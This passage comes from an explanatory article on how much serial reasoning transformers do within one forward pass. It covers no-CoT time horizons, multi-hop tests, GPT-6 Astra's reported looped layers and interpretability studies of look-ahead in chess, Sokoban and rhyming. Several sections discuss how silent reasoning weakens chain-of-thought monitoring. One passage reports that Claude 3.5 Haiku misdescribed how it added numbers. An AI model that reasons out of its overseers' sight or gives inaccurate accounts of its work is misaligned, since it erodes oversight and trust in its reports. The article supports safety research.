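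Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing their tests to an exam in which students must integrate by hand so that the teacher can see whether they understand. Excluding tools is reasonable for studying how reliably a model carries out steps itself, but it makes the results a poor guide to which problems the same model can solve with a computer. Tests of either kind, with or without tools, don't yield a lower bound on the resources any transformer needs.

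### Counting the operations in one pass

Apple's researchers inferred a limit from experiments. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, instead try to derive one from arithmetic. They argue as follows:

1. A transformer of width d that reads N tokens performs roughly N²d operations, whatever the tokens mean. For instance, Llama-3.2-3B always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt.
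2. Some tasks require more operations than that.
3. A model given such a task must therefore answer wrongly, or be right only by accident.

They conclude that a language model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt. They conclude the same about AI agents, including agents that check each other's work.

The paper's own example shows how little this restricts a real model. If n is at most 17, then n³ is at most 4,913, and Llama-3.2-3B performs about 22 million times as many operations. The formula N²d also falls far short of the measured count, giving fewer than a million operations for this model's width of 3,072. It leaves out most of the operations, which come from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's roughly 3.2 billion weights.

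Matrix multiplication, the paper's example of a task that is too hard, doesn't need more computation than the formula allows. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the ordinary method takes a million multiplications. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 entries, so N² is at least 400 million. The margin grows for larger matrices.

Sikka and Sikka also confuse upper and lower bounds. The ordinary method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ steps, but mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. Sikka and Sikka likewise estimate that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10^17 routes. They set aside cleverer methods, but one from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, because it stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities. The theorem they cite, that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, proves that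 some problems are hard, but not that matrix multiplication or route planning is one of them.

The most important gap is that the count covers only one pass over the prompt, while a model runs again for every token it produces. Sikka and Sikka doubt that these extra runs help, because each has the same limit and the number of tokens is too small for many tasks. Their first reason fails because each run needs to do only a small part of the task. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable transformer can solve every problem in P if it writes enough intermediate steps.

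Their second reason is sound for some tasks. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes over a million moves, so listing them at ten tokens each would take about ten million tokens. But anyone who has to list the moves faces the same problem, and a program of a few lines can print them.

Press coverage tended to make the conclusion sound stronger, as in Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The article reports that the paper had not gone through peer review, and that Vishal Sikka himself agrees that components built around a language model can overcome the limit. An agent that can run programs already has such a component.

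Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* adds that a model cannot recognise when a task exceeds its capacity. Counting operations doesn't establish this, because recognising that a task is too long can take far fewer operations than doing it. In the Hanoi experiments, some models made the opposite mistake and stopped even though they had enough tokens to finish.

### When a limit does apply

A proved limit can still rule out a behaviour for a particular model, but only under demanding conditions:

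- The limit must cover the system as people use it, including any written steps and tools.
- It must give a figure for the model's actual size and for inputs that it can read.
- The inputs on which the model must fail should be common, or at least likely to come up.
- The weights must not already contain the answers or a shortcut to them.

A puzzle from cryptography comes close to meeting all four. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996 as a way to lock a message for a chosen length of time. The solver squares a number, divides the square by a huge number M and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, a million times in all. M is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers believe that someone who doesn't know the primes can't finish much faster by working in parallel, even when the starting number is chosen at random.

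By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, Gemma 3 27B can do at most 11,662 elementary steps in sequence between one token and the next. If cryptographers are right that a million repeated squarings modulo a product of large primes must be done one after another unless you know the primes, the model has practically no chance of giving the result immediately. The primes must be chosen after the model is trained, because weights that contained them could provide a shortcut. The limit disappears once the model can run a program, since an ordinary computer can do the million squarings in a few seconds.

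## How much serial work models do without writing it down

A limit on depth gives an upper bound on the serial work a model can do in one forward pass. To measure how much a trained model does in practice, researchers ask it questions without letting it write any working, then score its answers and rate each question's difficulty. The hardest questions it still gets right indicate how much work it can do without writing it down.

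Most of the difficulty is in the scale used to measure serial work. Ideally, it would count the fewest sequential steps each question requires, but nobody can prove what that number is for an ordinary exam question. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as how long a person takes.

### Three minutes of human work

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, software tool use and some AI safety topics. Prompts written for each benchmark told the models to answer without a chain of thought ("CoT"), and output format restrictions left no room for one.

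The researchers used two measures of difficulty, one of which was the average time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They had real times for some benchmarks and ran small trials with people for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for estimates after showing it examples of human times.

The other measure was how much text o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that reasons in writing, needs to answer the same question. It tried each question eight times, and the researchers used the length of the shortest chain of thought that led to a correct answer. They dropped the questions o3-mini never solved, which models without a chain of thought rarely solved either.

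For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success rate. If t is the human time for a question, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's *no-CoT time horizon*. Suppose that h is three minutes and k is 1. The model then solves 67 per cent of the questions that take a person 90 seconds, 33 per cent of the six-minute ones and 20 per cent of the twelve-minute ones.

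| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Time for horizons to double | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for doubling | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The interval for human time is very wide. The horizon grows by 44 per cent a year at the low end and more than quadruples each year at the high end. The interval for tokens may be too narrow, because the researchers allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts.

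Models have improved faster when they are allowed to write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and the researchers conclude that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass.

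### What the two scales measure

GPT-5.5 can have a three-minute horizon without performing all the steps a human takes in three minutes. Opus 4.5 estimated that the octopus problem takes a strong competitor three to four minutes, but two multiplications finish it once the solver sees how to count the pairs. The competitor probably spends the rest of the time reading, trying ideas and checking. A network may do some of that in parallel, or skip it because it has learned from many similar problems.

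The token scale has a similar weakness, because it measures how much serial work o3-mini used, which can be far more than another model needs. o3-mini runs through all its layers once for each token, so writing 1,500 tokens takes 1,500 passes in sequence. GPT-5.5 gets about half the questions of that difficulty right without writing any working, and when the answer is a single token, it makes only one pass. So a model with GPT-5.5's training needs far fewer than 1,500 passes for the questions GPT-5.5 gets right.

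Errors in the estimated human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every estimate were double the true time, GPT-5.5's horizon would fall to a minute and a half, but the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the error grew or shrank with difficulty. When Ward and colleagues used only the questions that people had been timed on, the doubling time was roughly the same. It also changed little when they left out any one model or added longer answers and tasks with several turns. Across subject areas, it ranged from 246 to 387 days.

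Memorisation is harder to exclude. The researchers acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, and think the headline figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". If newer models were trained on more of these questions or similar ones, their horizons will rise even if they calculate no more than older models. The researchers have kept their datasets off the public internet, which should at least protect future tests.

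They describe their result as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model can do silently. Models that normally reason in writing may do badly when they have to answer at once, because their training did not prepare them for it, and better prompts might raise the scores. But memorisation can inflate the figure. If a model recalls the answer to a ten-minute question, its score includes ten minutes of work it didn't do. The horizon is therefore not strictly a lower bound on silent reasoning, though it is one on what a model can answer without writing.

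### Filler adds width

Models can also do more work without writing it down, even with no more depth. Greenblatt found that *filler*, such as a meaningless count after each problem, improved Opus 4.5's scores.

Suppose a problem asks for the one whole number up to 300 with some property. Each of 300 filler positions could test a different number in parallel, and the final position could collect the result through attention. But filler would hardly help with 300 calculations that each start from the previous result, because it cannot carry results from the last layers back to the first. It makes the circuit wider, but deepens it only by the few extra steps needed to sum over a longer text.

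We can't tell from the scores how Opus 4.5 uses the extra positions. But as late as 2024, researchers found that language models gained nothing from filler. Attention could reach the extra positions in those models too, so their architecture already allowed them to benefit. Presumably, newer models have learned to use these positions. The earlier failure was a limit of that generation of trained models rather than of transformers in general.

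### Questions that need several facts in a row

*Multi-hop* questions test serial work more directly, because the model needs each fact to look up the next. Opus 4.5 always succeeded when it could look up two facts in parallel and add them, but always failed when it had to use such a sum to find an element's name.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani tested two OpenAI models on longer chains. The models were GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One question takes three steps: work out which inventor gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions describe Belgrade indirectly, as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, and then describe the Danube indirectly too.

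| Where the chain starts | Steps in sequence | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani asked each question at least 20 times, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for either model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Both models failed every time at a cipher whose rule they had to work out from one example.

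The questions were new, so Astra can hardly have memorised the answers, but it could still have skipped steps. It might have guessed the right name from the words "inventor", "airport" and "Danube" without identifying the capital. Subramani thinks this is possible for some questions but unlikely for most. The fall in Astra's accuracy from 100 to 20 per cent also suggests that longer descriptions were harder for it, though the drop from 70 to 62 per cent in the table is only four answers out of 50 and could easily be chance. Asking one question 50 times also measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it handles chains of that length in general.

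Subramani began the experiment because of early indications that Astra's no-CoT time horizon was about 30 minutes, though the post cites no source for them. On Ward and colleagues' trend, horizons would not reach even 25 minutes until 2030. Subramani first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, but now thinks this is less likely. However, Astra's success on new questions about airports and rivers doesn't rule out that it had seen the mathematics problems behind the 30-minute figure.

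Astra also fails at multi-hop questions that Subramani estimates a person who knew the facts could answer in less than two minutes. If the 30-minute figure is also right, the time a person takes is a poor guide to how many steps must be done one after another. A network may be able to do a lot of the work in a long mathematics problem in parallel, but it can do almost none of the work in a short chain of facts that way.

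### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used looped layers, a method also called *recurrent depth*. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing, and they can read less of its work when it can do more between one token and the next.

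Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. But the statement about GPT-4 does not mention loops, and Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that it would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but says OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

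Raschka also doubts that loops would greatly affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read. He compares a loop to extra layers that share their weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, passes each token through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again. It does as much computation as an ordinary model with 44 layers and stores as many intermediate results, but needs half as many weights for its layers. Its developers found that a third pass helped a little, but not enough to be worth adding.

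Looping therefore reduces the memory needed for weights but not the number of operations. Kahn writes that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, but Raschka describes a study that found a much smaller advantage. The researchers ran the middle half of a network twice and adjusted its other dimensions to keep the computation per token about the same. They estimated that the looped design needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well.

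Astra tends to write less than Sol for the same accuracy. Raschka suggests that better models make fewer mistakes and so have less to correct, which is a simpler explanation than Astra doing more work silently. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, writes about 80 per cent more to reach similar results, and he sees no reason to conclude that Sol is much harder to interpret. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder than Sol to monitor through its chain of thought. According to Raschka, Astra's detailed safety report mostly links this to shorter and less informative chains, which does not establish that loops are the cause.

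### Are two loops the same as twice the layers?

A model that runs 22 layers twice has the same depth as one with 44 separate layers, but the two may not be equally good at multi-hop questions. Suppose the 44-layer model stores who works in which office in layer 10 and who manages whom in layer 30. It can't find the office of Ann's manager in one pass, because by the time it has the manager's name, it is past the layer that stores the offices. To answer reliably, it would need a second copy of the office list in a layer after 30. A looped model needs only one copy, because it can find the manager's name on the first loop and look up the office on the second.

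Subramani suggests that this might explain Astra's results. A loop gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and it can pass back far more information than one written token could carry. Raschka describes an experiment that fits this idea, in which looping barely changed how much a model with a fixed number of weights could memorise, but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. However, nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, and Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training and data.

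A factor of two in depth could also change the no-CoT horizon by much more than a factor of two. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the week of the report, cites experiments by Ward and colleagues in which the no-CoT horizon of open models doubled with about 1.3 times as many layers. If the number of layers were the only cause, twice the layers would give about six times the horizon. But deeper models usually differ in other ways, and the post says that several of these factors make the figure unreliable. It also says that an extra loop through existing layers would probably help less than adding the same number of new layers.

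### How far loops could go

Greenblatt's main concern is that the number of loops may be adjustable. OpenAI's statement is consistent with a model that now uses few loops but could use many more with little or no extra training. In an ordinary model, any added layers would have to be trained.

Experiments with smaller models give mixed evidence on whether running more loops would help. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, on varying numbers of loops so that users could choose a number when they ran it. Raschka reports that its scores on a test of picking the most sensible end to a passage levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept rising. This is to be expected if the mathematics and programming problems need more steps in sequence. But other looped models use far fewer loops. Nanbeige uses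 two, and ByteDance's Ouro uses four.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much, and a threshold means little without an agreed way to count serial operations. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. He puts one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the limit would allow 250 passes. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues count up to 11,662 steps in a single pass of Gemma 3 27B, and nine such passes would exceed the limit.

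Geoffrey Irving, who also works on AI safety, rejects the whole approach. He reports that experts in circuit complexity told him a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. A limit in the hundreds, he says, "is a fake bound". The five cups example shows why he might be right, since 17 rounds of combining neighbouring instructions are enough to follow 131,000 of them. His objection also applies to deep transformers without loops, which suggests that how much a model can do without writing it down was already a pressing question before Astra.

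### When depth grows with the text

The comparison between loops and layers holds only if the model stores the results of each loop separately. As a transformer processes a text, each layer stores some of its results for every token, and the same layer reads them at later tokens. In a looped model with separate stores, the first pass at a new token can read only the results of first passes at earlier tokens, the second pass only those of second passes, and so on. Information can get from a late pass back to an early one only through a written token, so the depth depends on the number of layers and loops, and hardly at all on the length of the text.

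Separate stores take up a lot of memory, and one can save some of it by letting passes share them. Huginn has an option of this kind. Suppose that a model makes ten passes but has room to store only five:

1. At the first token, pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, pass 7 overwrites what pass 2 stored, and so on.
2. At the second token, pass 1 consults the first store and finds the results of pass 6.
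3. Those results then go through another five passes at the second token before pass 6 stores them again.
4. At the third token, pass 1 picks them up once more.

A calculation can advance by about five passes at every token, so after 1,000 tokens it could have gone through about 5,000 passes in sequence, although no token received more than ten. A model that works this way is much closer to a recurrent network than to a transformer with a few extra layers.

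In the statement about GPT-4, Pachocki does not specify whether OpenAI counts depth for one token or along a whole text, or how Astra stores its results. The two counts would be nearly the same if Astra uses separate stores, but could differ enormously if it uses shared ones.

There are practical reasons to doubt that developers would want this. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one store between their two passes, which halved the memory it needed, but the model performed worse and they released the version with separate stores. Training is a bigger obstacle. A transformer is normally trained on all the tokens of a text at once. If pass 1 at each token had to wait for pass 6 at the token before, training would have to process the text one token at a time, losing much of the speed that makes large models affordable. Developers could wait until after training to introduce sharing, but then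 the model would not have been trained to use the longer path.

Raschka describes another design, the *full-bandwidth transformer* from August 2026, which deliberately passes information from token to token by mixing the final internal state at one token into the input for the next. With this design, a base model with a billion weights wrote shorter chains of thought on a set of mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy. The chains were no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They did not test whether adding layers would have shortened the chains as much.

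### OpenAI's study of its own models

When Pachocki answered the report about Astra, he added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI published a fuller account on 10 November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examine how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. (OpenAI has since brought out GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safety tests Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews.)

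The study finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their *base model*, the network before any specialised training, has lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token has risen from 37 per cent to 40 per cent, and then to more than 45 per cent.

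We should expect models that predict text better to also do more reasoning silently. If a text contains the line "132 × 832 = 109,824", a model can predict the digits well only if it works out the product before they appear. People leave out most of their working when they write, so a model that learns to predict their text has to learn to fill some of it in. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that prediction and silent reasoning are strongly correlated, and calls on other companies to publish measurements of both for their models.

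Such a correlation cannot separate the causes, because successive models also differ in size, data and design. Pachocki and colleagues themselves report that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So this kind of reasoning may improve without any change in architecture, as Pachocki said in September, and the critics may still be right that such changes speed up the improvement.

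Economics also affects how much models write. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one with a short chain. The small model is easier to monitor, but its long chain takes more computation, so a company with millions of users has a reason to prefer the large one.

Subramani objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain Astra's success with multi-hop questions, because some specific mechanism must allow more steps in one pass. A model could fit in more steps without added depth by using its layers better. When Gurnee and colleagues watched Opus 4.5 work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first intermediate result became prominent only 71 per cent of the way through the network, and the second appeared 8 per cent of the depth later. At that pace, the layers after the first result had room for three more steps.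 If better training moved the first result to 30 per cent of the depth, there would be room for eight.

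## Whether game-playing and language models search or use learned shortcuts

A network that can perform several steps in one forward pass could use them to try out possible futures before it chooses a move or a word. If training has given it enough rules of thumb, it could instead go directly from a situation to a good choice. Either method can produce strong chess or a neat rhyme, so researchers have looked inside networks to find out which one they use. The method affects how much serial computation the behaviour takes and which unfamiliar inputs are likely to cause mistakes.

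### What would count as search

In one chess puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who searches would imagine this line and several others, compare where they lead and choose the best. A player who knows enough patterns might recognise from the arrangement of pieces that a knight sacrifice would work, without imagining any later moves.

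Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network could fail this definition in any of three ways, so researchers need to check that:

- its internal state represents steps that it has not yet taken;
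- it represents at least two possible futures and rates one above another;
- changing a represented future changes what the network does now.

A network that represents one future and acts on it has *look-ahead*. It searches only if it also compares that future with others.

A probe that predicts a model's future outputs is not enough to show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that one could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though it has nothing to plan. The most important studies therefore also intervene on the model's internal activations.

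### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network reads one board position and rates every legal move in a single forward pass of 15 layers. It is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for traces of a future move at the square where the piece would land.

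They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. This selection removed many puzzles that simple rules could solve. They counted each player's turn as a move, so in the puzzle above the knight makes the first move, the pawn the second and the rook the third.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original. Doing this in layer 10 at the landing square of the *third* move weakened the network's preference for the correct *first* move. The average effect would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, would on average cut 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

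They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one number controlling this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability of the correct move. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

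A rule of thumb for this sacrifice would also have to check h4, because the sacrifice works only if the rook can get there. So the importance of that square doesn't prove that the network considers later moves. Another experiment is harder to explain by a rule of thumb. The network has attention heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. The researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of the square where it lands, so that the network could not easily work out what the piece would do from there. In 60 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the probability the network gave the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

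### Does the chess network compare lines?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. It used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other.

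Some of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one line strengthens its rival. But the interference worked at a square that the weakened line would reach only later, which suggests that the network scores each first move partly by what follows it. This is the best evidence that the network does a small amount of search. The evidence would be stronger if opponents' replies had more effect on the network's choice, since a chess player has to allow for them. A reply on a separate square didn't have a large direct effect in any of Cruz's groups of puzzles, although probes could detect some information about replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may mostly be obvious.

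Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. He could not tell whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a network that learned to play the game well by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or a simulator of the game. The network has three layers, runs them three times per game step, and keeps its internal state from one step to the next.

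In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps of a level, these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaces some that turn out to be blocked.

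To find out whether the routes control what the network does, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. When they added signals for the long route to the activations in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels, and a box did so in 80.6 per cent. Random signals of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

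Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted the direction of a box's move 50 steps in advance with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the plan turned a box in the chosen direction 49 per cent of the time, less often than in the specially designed levels.

They also made the network stand still for six steps at the start of a level, which gave it 54 more sequential layers of computation. This raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the plans the probe read became longer and more accurate. In the levels it could solve only with this extra time, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

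The network sometimes delays without being forced to, by walking in a circle before it touches a box. It loses points with each step, but its plan improves faster while it circles. Forcing it to delay for six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles. This is good evidence that the network does useful computation during the delay, because a fixed rule for choosing moves would gain nothing from seeing the same board again.

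Researchers disagree about whether the network's computation is search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that starts from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gives each plan a value, and the time the network needed did not match the number of positions that a standard search algorithm would examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and choose the best.

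A later study of the network's connections, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), offers a possible explanation. It found units that store future moves, and connections that extend a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. The network can therefore reject a bad route without first listing and scoring complete plans. Whether that counts as search depends on how strictly the definition requires alternatives to be compared.

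### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme before it starts the second line, or only when it reaches the last word. Anthropic reports that its researchers expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, chooses the rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit".

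"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented the word "rabbit" after finishing the first line and before starting the second, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a second line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word, even though "green" does not rhyme with the first line.

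Hanna and Ameisen, who extended this work to open models, call something planning only if a representation of the future word causes the model to write that word later and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. The experiment with "green" is evidence of both. But it doesn't show that the model composed a line for each possible rhyme and compared the results, so it is clearer evidence of planning than of search.

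Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and found much less planning. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that will say "accountant" must first write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a" in such cases, while the largest usually chose "an". Its activations contained features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and switching these off made "an" less likely.

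In tests with couplets, the researchers changed the models' features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seemed to represent a rhyme in advance but did little to fit the preceding words to it.

Other studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is:

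- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, whose rhymes the researchers could change by altering their activations.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families of models they tested, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information. The others kept looking back at the word they had to rhyme with.
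- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that small models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. Altering the activations at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 lines. The same method almost always changed the very next token, but its effect had disappeared six words later.

The choice of experiment may explain part of the disagreement. Adding a strong signal for a new rhyme shows that a model *can* use information at that position. Ma and Rui tested whether the model normally uses it, by replacing the activations there with others the model had produced. A model that usually uses information from the first line instead could respond to the added signal and still fail their test.

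Larger models also showed stronger planning in several of these experiments, but none of these studies repeats the rhyme test on the leading models of 2026. *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges that small models may also plan in a form that the researchers' tools miss.

### Arithmetic and board games with partial rules

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. The estimate only has to narrow the answer down to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because just one of them ends in 5. The model can do both parts at the same time, without a separate step for carrying the 1. But when it was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the method that children learn at school.

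*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found even more fragmented methods in other language models. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron favours "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classified it partly as a rule for results from 4 to 6. The combined effect of these neurons explains most of the models' accuracy, although none of them adds the two numbers.

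Partial rules like these need little serial depth, since a network can apply them all at once. But a rule learned from three-digit sums may be useless for longer ones, so a correct sum is poor evidence that a model will correctly add numbers of every length.

Partial rules can also be steps in a longer calculation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, seemed to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 one operation at a time, but it could have done each operation by combining partial rules.

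A network's knowledge of a game board can be fragmented in the same way. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from only a list of earlier moves. A simple probe can recover the whole board from the network's activations if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. This suggests a single, orderly record of the game, but a preliminary analysis of an eight-layer version found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, that raised or lowered the network's estimate of what was on a square. The analysis could not rule out that the network had also learned a more compact method.

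### Why look-ahead needs rules of thumb

Look-ahead in a forward pass depends on shortcuts, because a network cannot examine every possible future. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30^7, or 22 billion, possible sequences for the next seven moves. The network in Leela has 109 million weights. Using each weight once for every square would take about 7 billion multiplications, or one for every three sequences, so the network must use learned knowledge to decide which few sequences to follow.

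Rules of thumb can also override what look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same chess network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer in turn. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but chose a wrong one at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

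Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results when repeated on these puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead still seemed to work even though the final answer was wrong. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers generally favour safer play than its earlier ones. When the researchers reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, a similar change raised its score from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

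The network can also estimate who is winning in any position it receives. When the researchers gave it the position after the correct move and the position after the wrong move it had chosen, it rated the correct one higher 97 per cent of the time. If it had compared the two positions this accurately before moving, it would have solved nearly all these puzzles. Any search it does in one pass must therefore be less thorough than that of a program that tries each move and uses the same network to evaluate the result.

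The training target cannot explain the mistakes either. The network learned to predict which moves a search program would examine most, and on the forgotten puzzles that program spent 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think that the network learned to prefer safe moves, which works well in ordinary games, and applied that preference in unusual positions where a sacrifice wins. They found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but tested the causes in only one.

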